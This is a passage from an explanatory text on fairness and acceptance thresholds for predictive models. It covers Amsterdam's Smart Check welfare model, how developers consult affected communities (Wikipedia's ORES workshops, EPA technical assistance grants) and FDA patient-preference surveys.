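The base rates can be calculated from the last two rows. Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of the group that did not need investigating. This was 17.68/43.88, or 40.3%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70/25.86, or 53.0%, for Dutch applicants, so the base rates were about 60% and 47%. Because the base rates differed, as with COMPAS, only a perfect model could have equalised every measure.

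These base rates cannot describe welfare applicants in general. Caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population, but more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". The city also admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had applied the label more readily to non-Dutch applicants, their 60% base rate would be too high, and some of the flags counted as correct for that group would have been wrong.

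The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials had considered how needless investigations affect people, and they wanted each group to bear the same burden of them. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of predictions, at the expense of the overall effect on vulnerable groups. Dutch applicants would have been the group in need of help under the false discovery rate.

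The false positive share is a reasonable measure of the burden on a group but is less suited to measuring an innocent person's risk. Suppose the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.70%, with the same base rates. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of a wrong flag (13.70/40.3), compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. The model would have passed the city's test, but innocent non-Dutch applicants could still have complained that it treated them worse.

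### Correcting the model

Nationality was not one of the 15 characteristics, but some of them could still be correlated with it. The bias was larger when the city grouped applicants by Western and non-Western nationality, with non-Western applicants almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The city responded by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model than others.

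Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled that way. The developers could give the investigation-worthy cases a weight of 1.25 in the Western group and 0.83 in the non-Western group, then swap those weights for the remaining cases. Both groups would then have a weighted base rate of 50%, so characteristics that merely correlate with nationality would predict the label less well. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, but the numbers here are invented.

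On the old data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate between the two groups grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

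The city corrected only for nationality, so men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city told the journalists that it had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model that treated migrants fairly on average could still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

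The city also measured bias in the existing process, which few organisations do before introducing a model. It found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's pattern. Before the pilot, the city stated in its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

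### The pilot

The city then tried the corrected model on new applications, although sources disagree about when. The city and the legal scholar Çapkurt, in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025), give April to August 2023. The Algorithm Register gives April to July, with an end date of September, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The pilot's design might explain part of the difference. The Pulitzer Center says the pilot began with a limited set of applications that a human also reviewed, while Lighthouse Reports describes a period when the model screened every incoming application.

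Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them (about 26%). The city told applicants about the model on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. To keep staff from simply trusting the model, the city had them check each flagged application using a list of six questions.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports did not find a clear cause. The reweighting had balanced the groups in one set of past cases, but that did not guarantee balance among new applicants.

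The gap may also be partly due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. If the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 13% of the time. If three-quarters of the flags were wrong, that probability would be about 5%. The pilot was therefore certainly too small to rule out bias against women, and probably too small to establish it.

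The two accounts of the pilot's performance also conflict. The city reported that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, drawing on the city's December 2023 evaluation, writes that it selected applications more effectively than staff had. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. More investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives, so the two accounts cannot both be right about false positives.

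Neither side had an ideal comparison, because the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications once the model had fully replaced their screening. The journalists had no stake in the project's success, but they relied on totals that city staff calculated for them. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences did not change the main findings.

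### What the cut-off of 0.56 implied

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the decision threshold was too low. If the scores had been calibrated, a threshold of 0.56 would have meant treating a needless investigation as about 1.27 times as bad as a missed case (0.56/0.44).

But the scores were poorly calibrated, because problem cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores were accurate for a population in which half the applications needed investigating, but the true share was 7%. At the threshold score of 0.56, the odds that an application needed investigating would fall from 1.27 to about 0.096 (1.27 × 0.07/0.93), which is about a 9% chance. Flagging it would make sense only if missing a case were at least about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city may therefore have been treating needless investigations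 as a minor harm, perhaps without anyone intending to.

The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. In the same illustration, an application would need a score of about 0.94 to have a true 56% chance of needing investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the differences between groups.

### The decision to end the project

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city stop using Smart Check. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. He also questioned whether the city should use AI on such a vulnerable group at all.

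Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot later that month. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* places the decision in autumn 2024, but the newsroom's methodology and the city's account both give November 2023. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink refused because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty".

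No model could meet that condition. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, which was one of the bodies that approved the project, points out that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, so the question is how much bias is acceptable. The city had chosen a metric, the false positive share, but the alderman's condition set no acceptance threshold for it. With a rule such as "no group may have a false positive share more than 10% above another's", the team would have known what it had to achieve and how large a pilot it needed.

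The city council's committee discussed the evaluation in February 2024. Two parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April, the council agreed with the alderman's decision. Its members had learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing them when they should have been asking for a decision.

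The Participation Council no longer existed by the time of the vote. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) records that the city council repealed the ordinance behind it on 24 January 2024. The stated reason was that an evaluation had found the participation system was not working properly. The city promised a new system and said it would consult organisations representing welfare recipients in the meantime. It did not link the repeal to Smart Check, but the repeal meant that the first body to object could not respond to Smart Check's final evaluation.

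When the city ended the project, it abandoned work that had cost roughly €535,000, including €35,000 for Deloitte, and returned the screening to caseworkers. The city's analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back to the old process was also a decision, and that the old process had its own biases. Van der Vliet also said that her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025.

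### The objection that a better model could not meet

Several of the Participation Council's complaints were about things the city could change. Removing year of birth stopped the model from using age directly, although other characteristics might still have been correlated with age. The city also published a description of the model, told applicants about it and chose a model that staff could interpret. It could have met part of the demand for democratic control by asking the city council to vote before the pilot.

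A model that flagged every application needing investigation and no others would have resolved complaints about wrong flags, but not the proportionality objection. The city would still have had to process every applicant's data to find a small minority. If 3% of the pilot's 1,582 applications were fraudulent, that would be about 47 people, and the city would have profiled more than 1,500 others to find them.

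The two sides disagreed partly because they were counting different things. The Participation Council referred to fraud, while the city also wanted to catch serious mistakes that could leave people in debt, so there were more cases for the model to find. Even so, caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries, and more than half of the investigations into applications found nothing wrong. These figures suggest that proven problems were not much more common than the 3% the Participation Council cited.

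De Zwart raised a more basic objection, asking whether a government may use data about people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next. Better calibration or further reweighting could not settle that question, and the law did not clearly settle it either. In 2020, a court in The Hague had struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for profiling citizens. Çapkurt thinks Amsterdam had a legal basis for Smart Check, and that staff had enough discretion to keep it outside the EU's ban on decisions based solely on profiling. But it was unclear whether the city told applicants why the model had flagged them, so Çapkurt could not say whether Smart Check met the requirements of the European Convention on Human Rights.

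The people who opposed Smart Check got the result they wanted about 20 months after their advice, but not for the reason they had stressed most. The Participation Council had argued that the experiment should end because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The alderman ended it because the pilot had not ruled out bias. If the results had appeared unbiased, the city might well have continued, leaving the original objection unanswered. Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but IJmker worried that the city still had no policy on when profiling was justified.

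### The national dispute in 2026

A national advisory body has since raised the same objection. The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), which the government set up partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal, published *Principes voor profilering* (2026) on 7 May. It called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling, including for fraud detection, and to limit the spread of such profiling. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. If the government continued profiling anyway, the commission wanted it to show that the profiling had no discriminatory effects.

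The commission argued that profiling is a choice about values, though officials often present it as a technical one. It found that the groups most affected often have little influence over how agencies develop, use and evaluate these systems, and that evidence of profiling's benefits is often missing. As alternatives, it proposed checking people at random or checking everyone.

Random checks would remove the objection to profiling, but they would not satisfy every definition of fairness. Suppose Amsterdam had investigated a random 10% of each group, and the base rates were those from its first test. Innocent people in both groups would have had the same 10% chance of being investigated. But needless investigations would have affected 5.3% of all Dutch applicants and 4.0% of non-Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the Dutch group was innocent. Random selection would therefore have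 been about 30% worse for Dutch applicants by the city's chosen measure.

Checking everyone is also fair in one sense, but it can be highly intrusive. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every welfare applicant. People who object to profiling might accept document checks for everyone but not home visits for everyone, so choosing a method does not settle how much investigation is tolerable.

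The commission has also developed a discrimination test, in which a public body's staff examine their own working practices over four sessions. MPs had wanted all public service providers to use it, but in a letter to parliament on 18 May, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, refused to make it compulsory (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2026). He argued that the test was too new, that staff would learn less from a compulsory checklist, and that some organisations already had suitable tools. According to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026), about 40 public bodies had used the test in the previous six months, and the ministry planned to spend more than €4.3 million on encouraging others to do so by 2030.

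Heerma refused only the test. It leaves each agency to examine itself and would not necessarily have stopped a project like Smart Check. He had not yet answered the call to end profiling. On 10 June, MP Beckerman (2026) asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken (2026) promised in a letter on 2 July to reply in the government's response to the commission's final report, but Heerma could not say when that response would come.

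## Choosing who speaks for affected people and helping them set a threshold

Amsterdam already had a council of welfare recipients and advocates to consult about its screening model. Many developers have no such body and must decide whom to ask, and their choice can change whether a model passes.

### Finding the people a model affects

A developer can start by asking who is harmed by each kind of error and who is worse off even when the model is right. In police face searches, a false positive can send officers to the home of an innocent person in the custody database, while a false negative can leave a crime unsolved. The innocent person might want a higher decision threshold and the victim of the crime might want a lower one, though neither uses the software.

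Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, campaign groups and researchers, advises developers in its *Guidance for Inclusive AI* to recruit people who will be affected by a product without using it, and people who openly criticise the company or AI. It also suggests publishing the selection criteria so that outsiders can object if someone is missing.

Few companies seem to do this. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with the practices of AI developers, using a survey of 130 practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders partly to give them more power over decisions, but only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for doing it. More of them wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or make the product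 easier to use (48%).

In the survey, 28% of practitioners said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. This means at most about one in seven practitioners whose system affected the public had involved it. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people.

Kallina and colleagues found no significant sign that teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. This result means little for the general public, since 4% of 130 is only about five people. The interviews offer a better explanation of the gap. Eight of the ten interviewees described possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what outsiders might tell it, and one reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Most outside involvement came late, through prototype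 and usability tests, and no interviewee had chosen a system's purpose with its users or the people it affected.

The survey is a rough guide to the industry. Most respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the researchers had to rely on screening questions to identify AI practitioners. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested in consulting people than their colleagues were, so the usual practice may be worse than they described.

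### Organisations, elected delegates or a random sample

An existing organisation is often the easiest representative to find. A patients' charity or a tenants' union knows the subject and can stay involved for months. But people tend to form organisations around serious harms that affect a few people, and those who suffer smaller, more widespread harms may have no one to speak for them. For example, a melanoma charity would worry about missed cancers, but healthy people sent for needless examinations are unlikely to have a charity.

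Elected delegates can claim authority from the people who chose them, and voters can replace them. Elections work for university students or a company's employees, who already form an electorate. They are much harder to hold among welfare applicants, who may belong to the group for only a few weeks, or people who happen to walk past a police camera. A standing body of delegates may also depend on the deployer to exist, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did.

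A random sample avoids relying on people who put themselves forward, although those who accept an invitation may differ from those who refuse. The organiser needs a list to draw from, and the deployer may hold the only one. Small panels can also miss minorities. If a minority makes up 5% of the people affected, a random panel of 20 has about a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95 to the power of 20).

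Reserving seats for minorities solves this problem for groups the organiser has thought of. It does not ensure a fair spread of opinion, because members of the same demographic group often disagree, as the studies of harm ratings found. The organiser should also ask candidates what they think of the model, and include some who would reject it however accurate it was.

The methods can be combined. A random panel could choose the threshold after hearing from organisations that know the subject, and those organisations could later check whether the developer kept to it, since the panel will have disbanded by then. A preference survey could reach many more people, but respondents would have less chance to question the developer or one another.

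### Reporting disagreement within the group

Members of any panel are likely to disagree, and an average can hide how much. Suppose 20 people each state the highest rate of false alerts they would accept from street cameras. Eight would accept up to ten per 10,000 faces, seven would accept up to two, and five would accept none. If the threshold were set at the average, 4.7, a system with a measured rate of four would pass even though 12 of the 20 people would reject it.

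The five people who answered "none" may also disagree, with some wanting a perfect system and others no cameras at all. Reporting how many people accept the measured result, how many would accept a better one, and how many would reject any result would be more informative. Partnership on AI lists conflicting feedback as a common problem, but mostly recommends looking more closely at differences within groups and checking the findings against other studies. These steps help explain a conflict but don't settle whose view should prevail, so the panel and developer should agree on a decision rule before they see any results.

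### Paying for time and independent advice

Unpaid consultation favours people with free time, and a developer's own engineers are poorly placed to advise its critics. The US Superfund programme, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs to deal with the country's most hazardous waste sites, offers a model for funding independent advice. Congress created technical assistance grants in 1986 so that people near a site could hire someone to explain the data and the proposed cleanup. The conditions below come from the EPA's *Grants for Technical Assistance* (2000), as in force in July 2026.

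| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| First grant | Up to $50,000 per site |
| Further money | Available if the group managed earlier funds well and the site meets three of ten signs of complexity, such as a study costing over $2 million or a cleanup expected to last more than eight years |
| Group's contribution | 20% of the project's cost, in cash or in kind; EPA can waive it for hardship before the last cleanup decision |
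| Who can apply | Incorporated non-profit groups of affected people; no polluters or groups they fund, local governments, universities or affiliates of national organisations |
| Number of grants | One per site at a time |
| Adviser | Must have relevant training, disclose any ties to the polluters and do no other work at the site |
| Forbidden uses | Lawsuits, lobbying, collecting new data, members' travel and challenges to EPA's final decisions |

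A group that receives the full $50,000 must contribute $12,500, since the grant is 80% of a $62,500 project. It can count its board members' unpaid hours towards that sum. The $50,000 limit has not changed since at least 2000, although prices have nearly doubled. California runs its own scheme for state cleanup sites, with grants of $40,000 to $150,000, according to CCLR's *California DTSC Technical Assistance Grant (TAG)*.

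EPA made 351 of these grants at 296 sites between 1988 and 2023, and 32 were active in September 2023, according to EPA's *Technical Assistance Grant (TAG) Program*. These counts show that the scheme can last, but not whether the advisers changed any cleanups. Grants of this size could also help pay for reviews of AI models. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000 for its work on the welfare model, so a first Superfund grant would have paid for a similar review for the Participation Council.

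Several of the grant's conditions would suit AI disputes. The adviser works for the community, and the money does not come from the company under scrutiny. An AI developer could pay into a fund that a regulator distributes, so that the developer could not choose its critics' expert. When several groups want the grant for one site, EPA invites them to form a coalition. If they don't, it ranks them partly by how well they represent the people affected. The adviser's final written reports go into a public collection, where neighbours outside the group can read them.

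Other conditions would have to change. The ban on collecting new data would stop an adviser from testing a model on a group the developer had overlooked, such as the full-time parents missing from Amsterdam's bias analysis. The ban on affiliates of national organisations makes sense when everyone affected lives near the same landfill, but the people in a police photograph database live all over the country. The timetable is also slow. The application deadline can be 60 days after the public notice, and a group then has up to 90 more days to correct its application. A company might release a new version of its model in that time.

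The grants also leave the group's own members largely unpaid. Partnership on AI advises developers to budget for participants' time and for costs such as travel, childcare and translation. An AI scheme would need to pay for these as well as for the adviser, or the panel would consist mostly of people who could afford to attend.

### The Model Card Authoring Toolkit

Once a group has members and an adviser, it needs a way to compare thresholds. *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested one such method with volunteer editors of the English and Dutch Wikipedias. Both sites used ORES, software that gives each edit a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to damage an article. Other tools flag the edits that score above a decision threshold so that volunteers can review them.

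Few editors had any say in that threshold. Administrators usually chose it, according to Shen and colleagues. *Formalize fallback rules for automatically determining ORES threshold levels*, an entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, describes a developer judging by eye whether a model was good enough and adjusting the levels if it was not.

Each workshop took two to three hours over Zoom. Participants first completed a survey and learned what ORES does. Each then worked alone with an interactive page that showed how moving the threshold changed the accuracy and error rates, overall and for newcomers, experienced editors and anonymous editors. They picked a threshold and wrote down their reasons, and the software turned these into a model card, a short summary of how a model performs.

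The participants then compared their choices in a table that showed the error rates and the effects on each group of editors. The table below is a simplified, invented version for 1,000 edits, 50 of them damaging.

| Decision threshold | Damaging edits caught | Damaging edits missed | Good edits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 | 34 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 9 | 94 |

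Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 catches ten more damaging edits and wrongly flags 15 more good ones, or 1.5 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.1 wrongly flags five more good ones for each extra catch. Someone who thinks a missed edit is three times as bad as a wrong flag would choose 0.3. The row they choose can also provide limits for accepting later versions of the model, such as no more than 19 good edits wrongly flagged and 24 damaging ones missed per 1,000 edits.

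The participants discussed what a good outcome would be for their community, what advantages each model had, and which one to recommend. They then wrote a joint proposal that began with general principles for future designers and ended with the model they chose and their reasons. If they disagreed, they could propose up to three models. A second survey followed.

The paper appears to swap false positives and false negatives when it equates minimising false positives with catching all damaging edits. A false positive is normally a good edit that the model flags. Participants seem to have used the term this way, since an editor who wanted few interruptions asked for a lower false positive rate.

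### What the Wikipedia workshops found

Shen and colleagues held two workshops with English Wikipedians and two with Dutch ones, with 15 participants in total. Fourteen completed the surveys. Their average rating of their own understanding of ORES rose from 5.36 to 7.64 out of 10, and their trust in it rose from 6.5 to 7.36. The number who gave overall accuracy top priority fell from nine to five. Only two of the four groups agreed on a model.

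The rise in understanding is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but participants rated themselves, and no comparison group simply read about ORES for two hours. The evidence for the change in priorities is weaker. Even if four people abandoned accuracy and nobody adopted it, four people equally likely to switch either way would all switch in the same direction one time in eight.

The discussions give a better idea of what the method can do. One English editor wanted few flags because he disliked being disturbed. Another wanted to see many edits and judge them herself, but recommended fewer false positives for new moderators, who might feel overwhelmed. A Dutch editor suggested an "orange light" for uncertain edits, between a clear flag and a clear pass. Another asked whether the small Dutch community needed ORES, since its volunteers already checked every anonymous edit. A comparison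 table could include a row for using no model, so that people who doubt they need one could choose that.

It is less clear whether discussion led people to better choices or only to more popular ones. One Dutch editor changed his mind after hearing that administrators disliked his preferred model. Shen and colleagues count this as seeing another point of view, but he could also have been deferring to people with more power on the site. Asking people to choose again in private after the discussion, and comparing their choices with the first set of model cards, would help to tell the two apart.

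The sample does not represent the people ORES affects. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, personal contacts and an online forum, so participants had to be active enough to see the invitation and interested enough to accept. Some people who signed up could not attend because of work or family, and one participant had to leave to buy a prepaid phone card. *Facilitating Public Deliberation of Algorithmic Decisions*, a draft plan for the project, lists newcomers and readers among the groups with a stake in ORES. But of the participants who described their experience, the newest had been on Wikipedia for six months and was already an administrator, and the researchers did not recruit anyone as a reader. The workshops therefore left out many of the people most likely to have a good edit wrongly flagged or to read a damaged article.

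There is no sign that Wikipedia adopted any of the chosen thresholds. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to build participants' decisions into a model. The Wikimedia Foundation has since moved away from ORES, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* presents the newer Revert Risk models as a more precise alternative.

Another project with Dutch Wikipedia did change a model. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes about 18 months of work on software that grades article quality. The Dutch editors had been trying to agree on a quality scale since 2004. When three of them graded each of 100 articles, they disagreed about 56. Some had very strictly applied a rule about citing sources, so the editors discussed the rule, relaxed it and moved it to a higher grade. The developers retrained the model on the revised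 scale and released it as a tool editors could switch on.

The quality project had advantages that the threshold workshops lacked. The developers had agreed to build what the editors decided on. A Dutch administrator acted as a go-between, collecting examples of odd behaviour every week and explaining them to the developers. The project also had no deadline, but a dispute over a model already in use may need one.

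### Recording disagreement in the test data

A group that agrees on a threshold can still disagree about which of the model's answers are errors. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) notes that most efforts to involve communities in measurement have them help define the test data. In *Wikibench* (2024), Kuo, Kim and colleagues built a tool for defining test data this way for Wikipedia, without requiring a single right answer for each item.

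An editor who reviews a change to an article can label it as damaging or not, judge whether the person who made it meant well, and record their own confidence. Only that editor can change their individual label. The first label also becomes the "primary" label, which is meant to express the community's shared view, and anyone may change it after discussion. The software does not choose the primary label by majority vote, because Wikipedia's rules favor discussion over polling.

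Keeping the individual labels and confidence ratings helps show why people disagree. When people disagree with low confidence, the case is probably ambiguous, but when they disagree with high confidence, they more likely hold different views. In one such case, some editors thought a divided link broke the style guide, while others thought it made the article easier to read.

In a one-week trial, 12 Wikipedians collected 757 edits. About 43% of the edits had a label from only one person, so disagreement on those edits could not be measured. A developer who wants to measure disagreement would need to set a minimum number of labels per item.

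The trial also showed that the choice of labels can reverse which model scores better. Using the community's labels, Kuo and colleagues found that ORES gave a damaging edit a higher score than a harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert Risk. Revert Risk's developers had found the opposite ranking because they counted an edit as bad if someone later undid it. But editors undo changes for many reasons. In one case, Revert Risk correctly predicted that an edit would be undone, but the edit was an attempt to remove vandalism, and the vandal had undone it.

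A developer can use the individual labels to check whether a model passes under each view. Suppose a test has 800 edits that everyone labels the same way and 200 that divide the community, and the model must be right about 85% of all 1,000 to pass. Judged by one member's labels, the model is right about 760 of the undisputed edits and 140 of the disputed ones, so it scores 90% and passes. Judged by the labels of someone who takes the opposite view of every disputed edit, it is right about only 60 of those, so it scores 82% and fails.

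### Whether lay people can judge the trade-offs

Developers may object that thresholds are too technical for the public. The workshops partly support this objection, because participants spent a lot of time on the terminology. One participant eventually explained a false positive to the others as a positive COVID test in someone who does not have the disease. Other communities might need more help, since Wikipedians are used to settling disputes in writing and this group included a software developer and several administrators.

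But much of the choice is not technical. A panel can say how many wrongly flagged edits it would accept to catch one more damaging edit, and its adviser can turn that number into a decision threshold. If the answer is three and the scores are calibrated, the threshold should be 0.25. The adviser can also check whether the test was large enough, which most panels can't reasonably be expected to do. But technical skill cannot determine how many wrong flags the panel should accept. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) similarly argues that even if a language model can describe a cultural object fully, the community still has to choose which depictions it wants.

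The evidence from Wikipedia only partly supports this division of labour. Participants gave sensible reasons for their thresholds, and their labels exposed a weakness in the developers' test. Nobody has shown that a panel of welfare applicants or hospital patients would do as well, and a mistake would harm them more than a badly edited article would.

### When consultation serves as cover

A developer can also consult people just to say that it did. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the official documents on a model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county commissioned an ethical review and two evaluations over four years, and held up the process as an example of responsible governance. Its process evaluation lists staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as the outside stakeholders, but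 not the families under investigation. Researchers had recorded affected families' concerns by 2019, yet no official document mentions officials receiving, considering or rejecting those concerns.

The advocacy groups may have raised some of the families' concerns, and officials may have discussed others without writing them down. Even so, the families could not find out what had happened to their objections. The county's 2024 evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities, so it could not address the objection that treating poverty as a sign of risk is itself harmful.

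A developer can less easily use consultation to make its own decisions look legitimate if it tells participants beforehand what they can change. Partnership on AI recommends doing this and letting participants leave if they disagree with the process. If people know that a panel can choose the threshold but not reject the model, those who oppose the model altogether can decide whether taking part is worthwhile.

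The panel's decision also has to hold when the developer updates the model. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that participants' findings often end up in a written report, and proposes turning them into tests that developers can rerun on every new version. A limit of 19 wrongly flagged edits per 1,000 would be easy to test this way. If the Wikipedia workshops had produced such a limit, the foundation could have checked Revert Risk against it before offering the model as a replacement for ORES.

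## Measuring the risk people will accept: lessons from medical device approval

A threshold workshop can show what a dozen people would accept after an afternoon's discussion, but estimating what thousands would accept takes a survey. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices, sometimes considers surveys of how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit.

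### Where preferences enter the FDA's decision

The FDA must have reasonable assurance that a high-risk device is safe and effective before approving it. The FDA's *Consideration of Benefit-Risk Approaches for Weight-Loss Devices* (2019) explains that the law requires reviewers to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. They consider how large, likely and lasting the benefits are, and how severe, frequent and lasting the harms are. They also consider uncertainty, alternative treatments and patients' views. But the law doesn't specify how much benefit justifies a given risk, so someone has to judge how many surgical complications are acceptable for a given amount of weight loss.

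Patient preference studies can inform that judgment by measuring which outcomes or treatments patients find desirable or acceptable compared with the alternatives. A trial that records patients' pain scores measures how they feel, but not how much pain they would accept for a benefit. MDIC's *Patient Centered Benefit-Risk Project Framework Report* (2015), from a partnership of regulators, companies and patient groups, uses the term "preference-sensitive" for decisions that depend on how patients weigh the outcomes.

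The FDA's current guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), replaced a 2016 version in March. It is not binding, and manufacturers choose whether to submit a preference study, though the FDA reports receiving more of these studies since 2016. The old version dealt mainly with whether to approve a device after its trial results were available. David Gebben, an FDA health economist, explains in a talk of the same title that the new version also covers earlier and later stages. For example, a company could ask patients which outcomes its trial should measure, or how they view a risk that emerges after the device is on sale.

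Preference evidence does not lower the standard of review, according to the FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making*, but it can change a decision. The FDA used to require a trained partner to be present when patients used a certain dialysis machine at home, because dialysis can in rare cases cause serious harm. The manufacturer's survey found that some patients would accept the risk of doing it alone, and this informed the FDA's decision to expand the machine's approved uses. In another case, parents worried about insulin pumps giving children unintended doses, so the FDA worked with a company to add a lockout, which made the product safer without anyone having to decide how many accidental doses were tolerable.

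### How a discrete choice experiment works

People find it hard to answer a question like "What risk of death would you accept to lose weight?" In a discrete choice experiment, researchers instead show people pairs of imperfect options, ask which they would choose, and work out the acceptable risk from the pattern of answers.

The first step is to choose the attributes, the features that differ between options, and a few levels for each. A hypothetical survey on weight-loss implants might use weight loss (5%, 10% or 20% of body weight) and the risk of a serious complication (2%, 5% or 8%). Interviews with patients should come before this choice, since a survey cannot measure the importance of something it leaves out. The PREFER Consortium's *PREFER Recommendations*, based on six years of research, similarly lists finding out which outcomes matter to patients as one of two main uses of preference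 studies, along with finding out which trade-offs they accept.

Next, the researchers combine the levels into choice tasks such as this one:

| | Implant A | Implant B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 10% | 20% |
| Risk of a serious complication | 2% | 8% |

Each person answers several tasks with different combinations. The researchers vary the levels as independently as they can, because if the implants with more weight loss always carried more risk, they could not separate the effects of the two attributes. They may add a task in which one implant is better in every way, to catch people who are not paying attention. They should also offer "neither" as an answer. Otherwise, someone who would never have an implant still has to choose one, and the results will make it look as if that person would accept some risk.

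The researchers then fit a model that gives each option a utility, a number for how attractive it is. With W for the percentage of body weight lost and R for the percentage risk of a complication, a simple version is:

V = b × W − c × R

The probability that a person chooses A over B depends on the difference in utility:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

A computer finds the values of b and c that make the survey answers most probable. Suppose b is 0.10 and c is 0.25. Implant A has a utility of 0.10 × 10 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and implant B has a utility of 0.10 × 20 − 0.25 × 8 = 0. The model predicts that about 62% of people would choose A.

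The maximum acceptable risk is the largest increase in risk that people would accept in return for a benefit. It equals the utility gained from the benefit divided by the utility lost per unit of risk. Raising weight loss from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 to utility, and each percentage point of risk subtracts 0.25, so the maximum acceptable risk is 1.0/0.25 = 4 percentage points. Implant B's risk is 8%, which is above the 6% at which it would be as attractive as A.

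The same numbers give the minimum acceptable benefit. Implant B adds six points of risk, which lowers utility by 1.5. To offset that, it would have to produce 15 points more weight loss than A, or 25% in total.

An AI developer could use this method to set an acceptance threshold. Suppose patients value each week cut from the wait for a skin examination at 0.05, and each additional missed melanoma per 100 at −0.10. They would then accept a screening model that cut the wait by ten weeks as long as it missed no more than five more melanomas per 100 than dermatologists do. If dermatologists catch 95%, the model has to catch at least 90%. The invented melanoma model from earlier caught 18 of 20, or 90%, but with only 20 cancers in the test, its true rate could be below 70%.

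The calculation assumes that each additional point of risk matters equally, but going from no risk of death to a small one may matter more than going from a small risk to a slightly larger one. The answers are also hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they face surgery. The survey's wording affects the results too. A 2024 study on the FDA's list of its own research found that people understand choice tasks better when the survey shows each risk separately.

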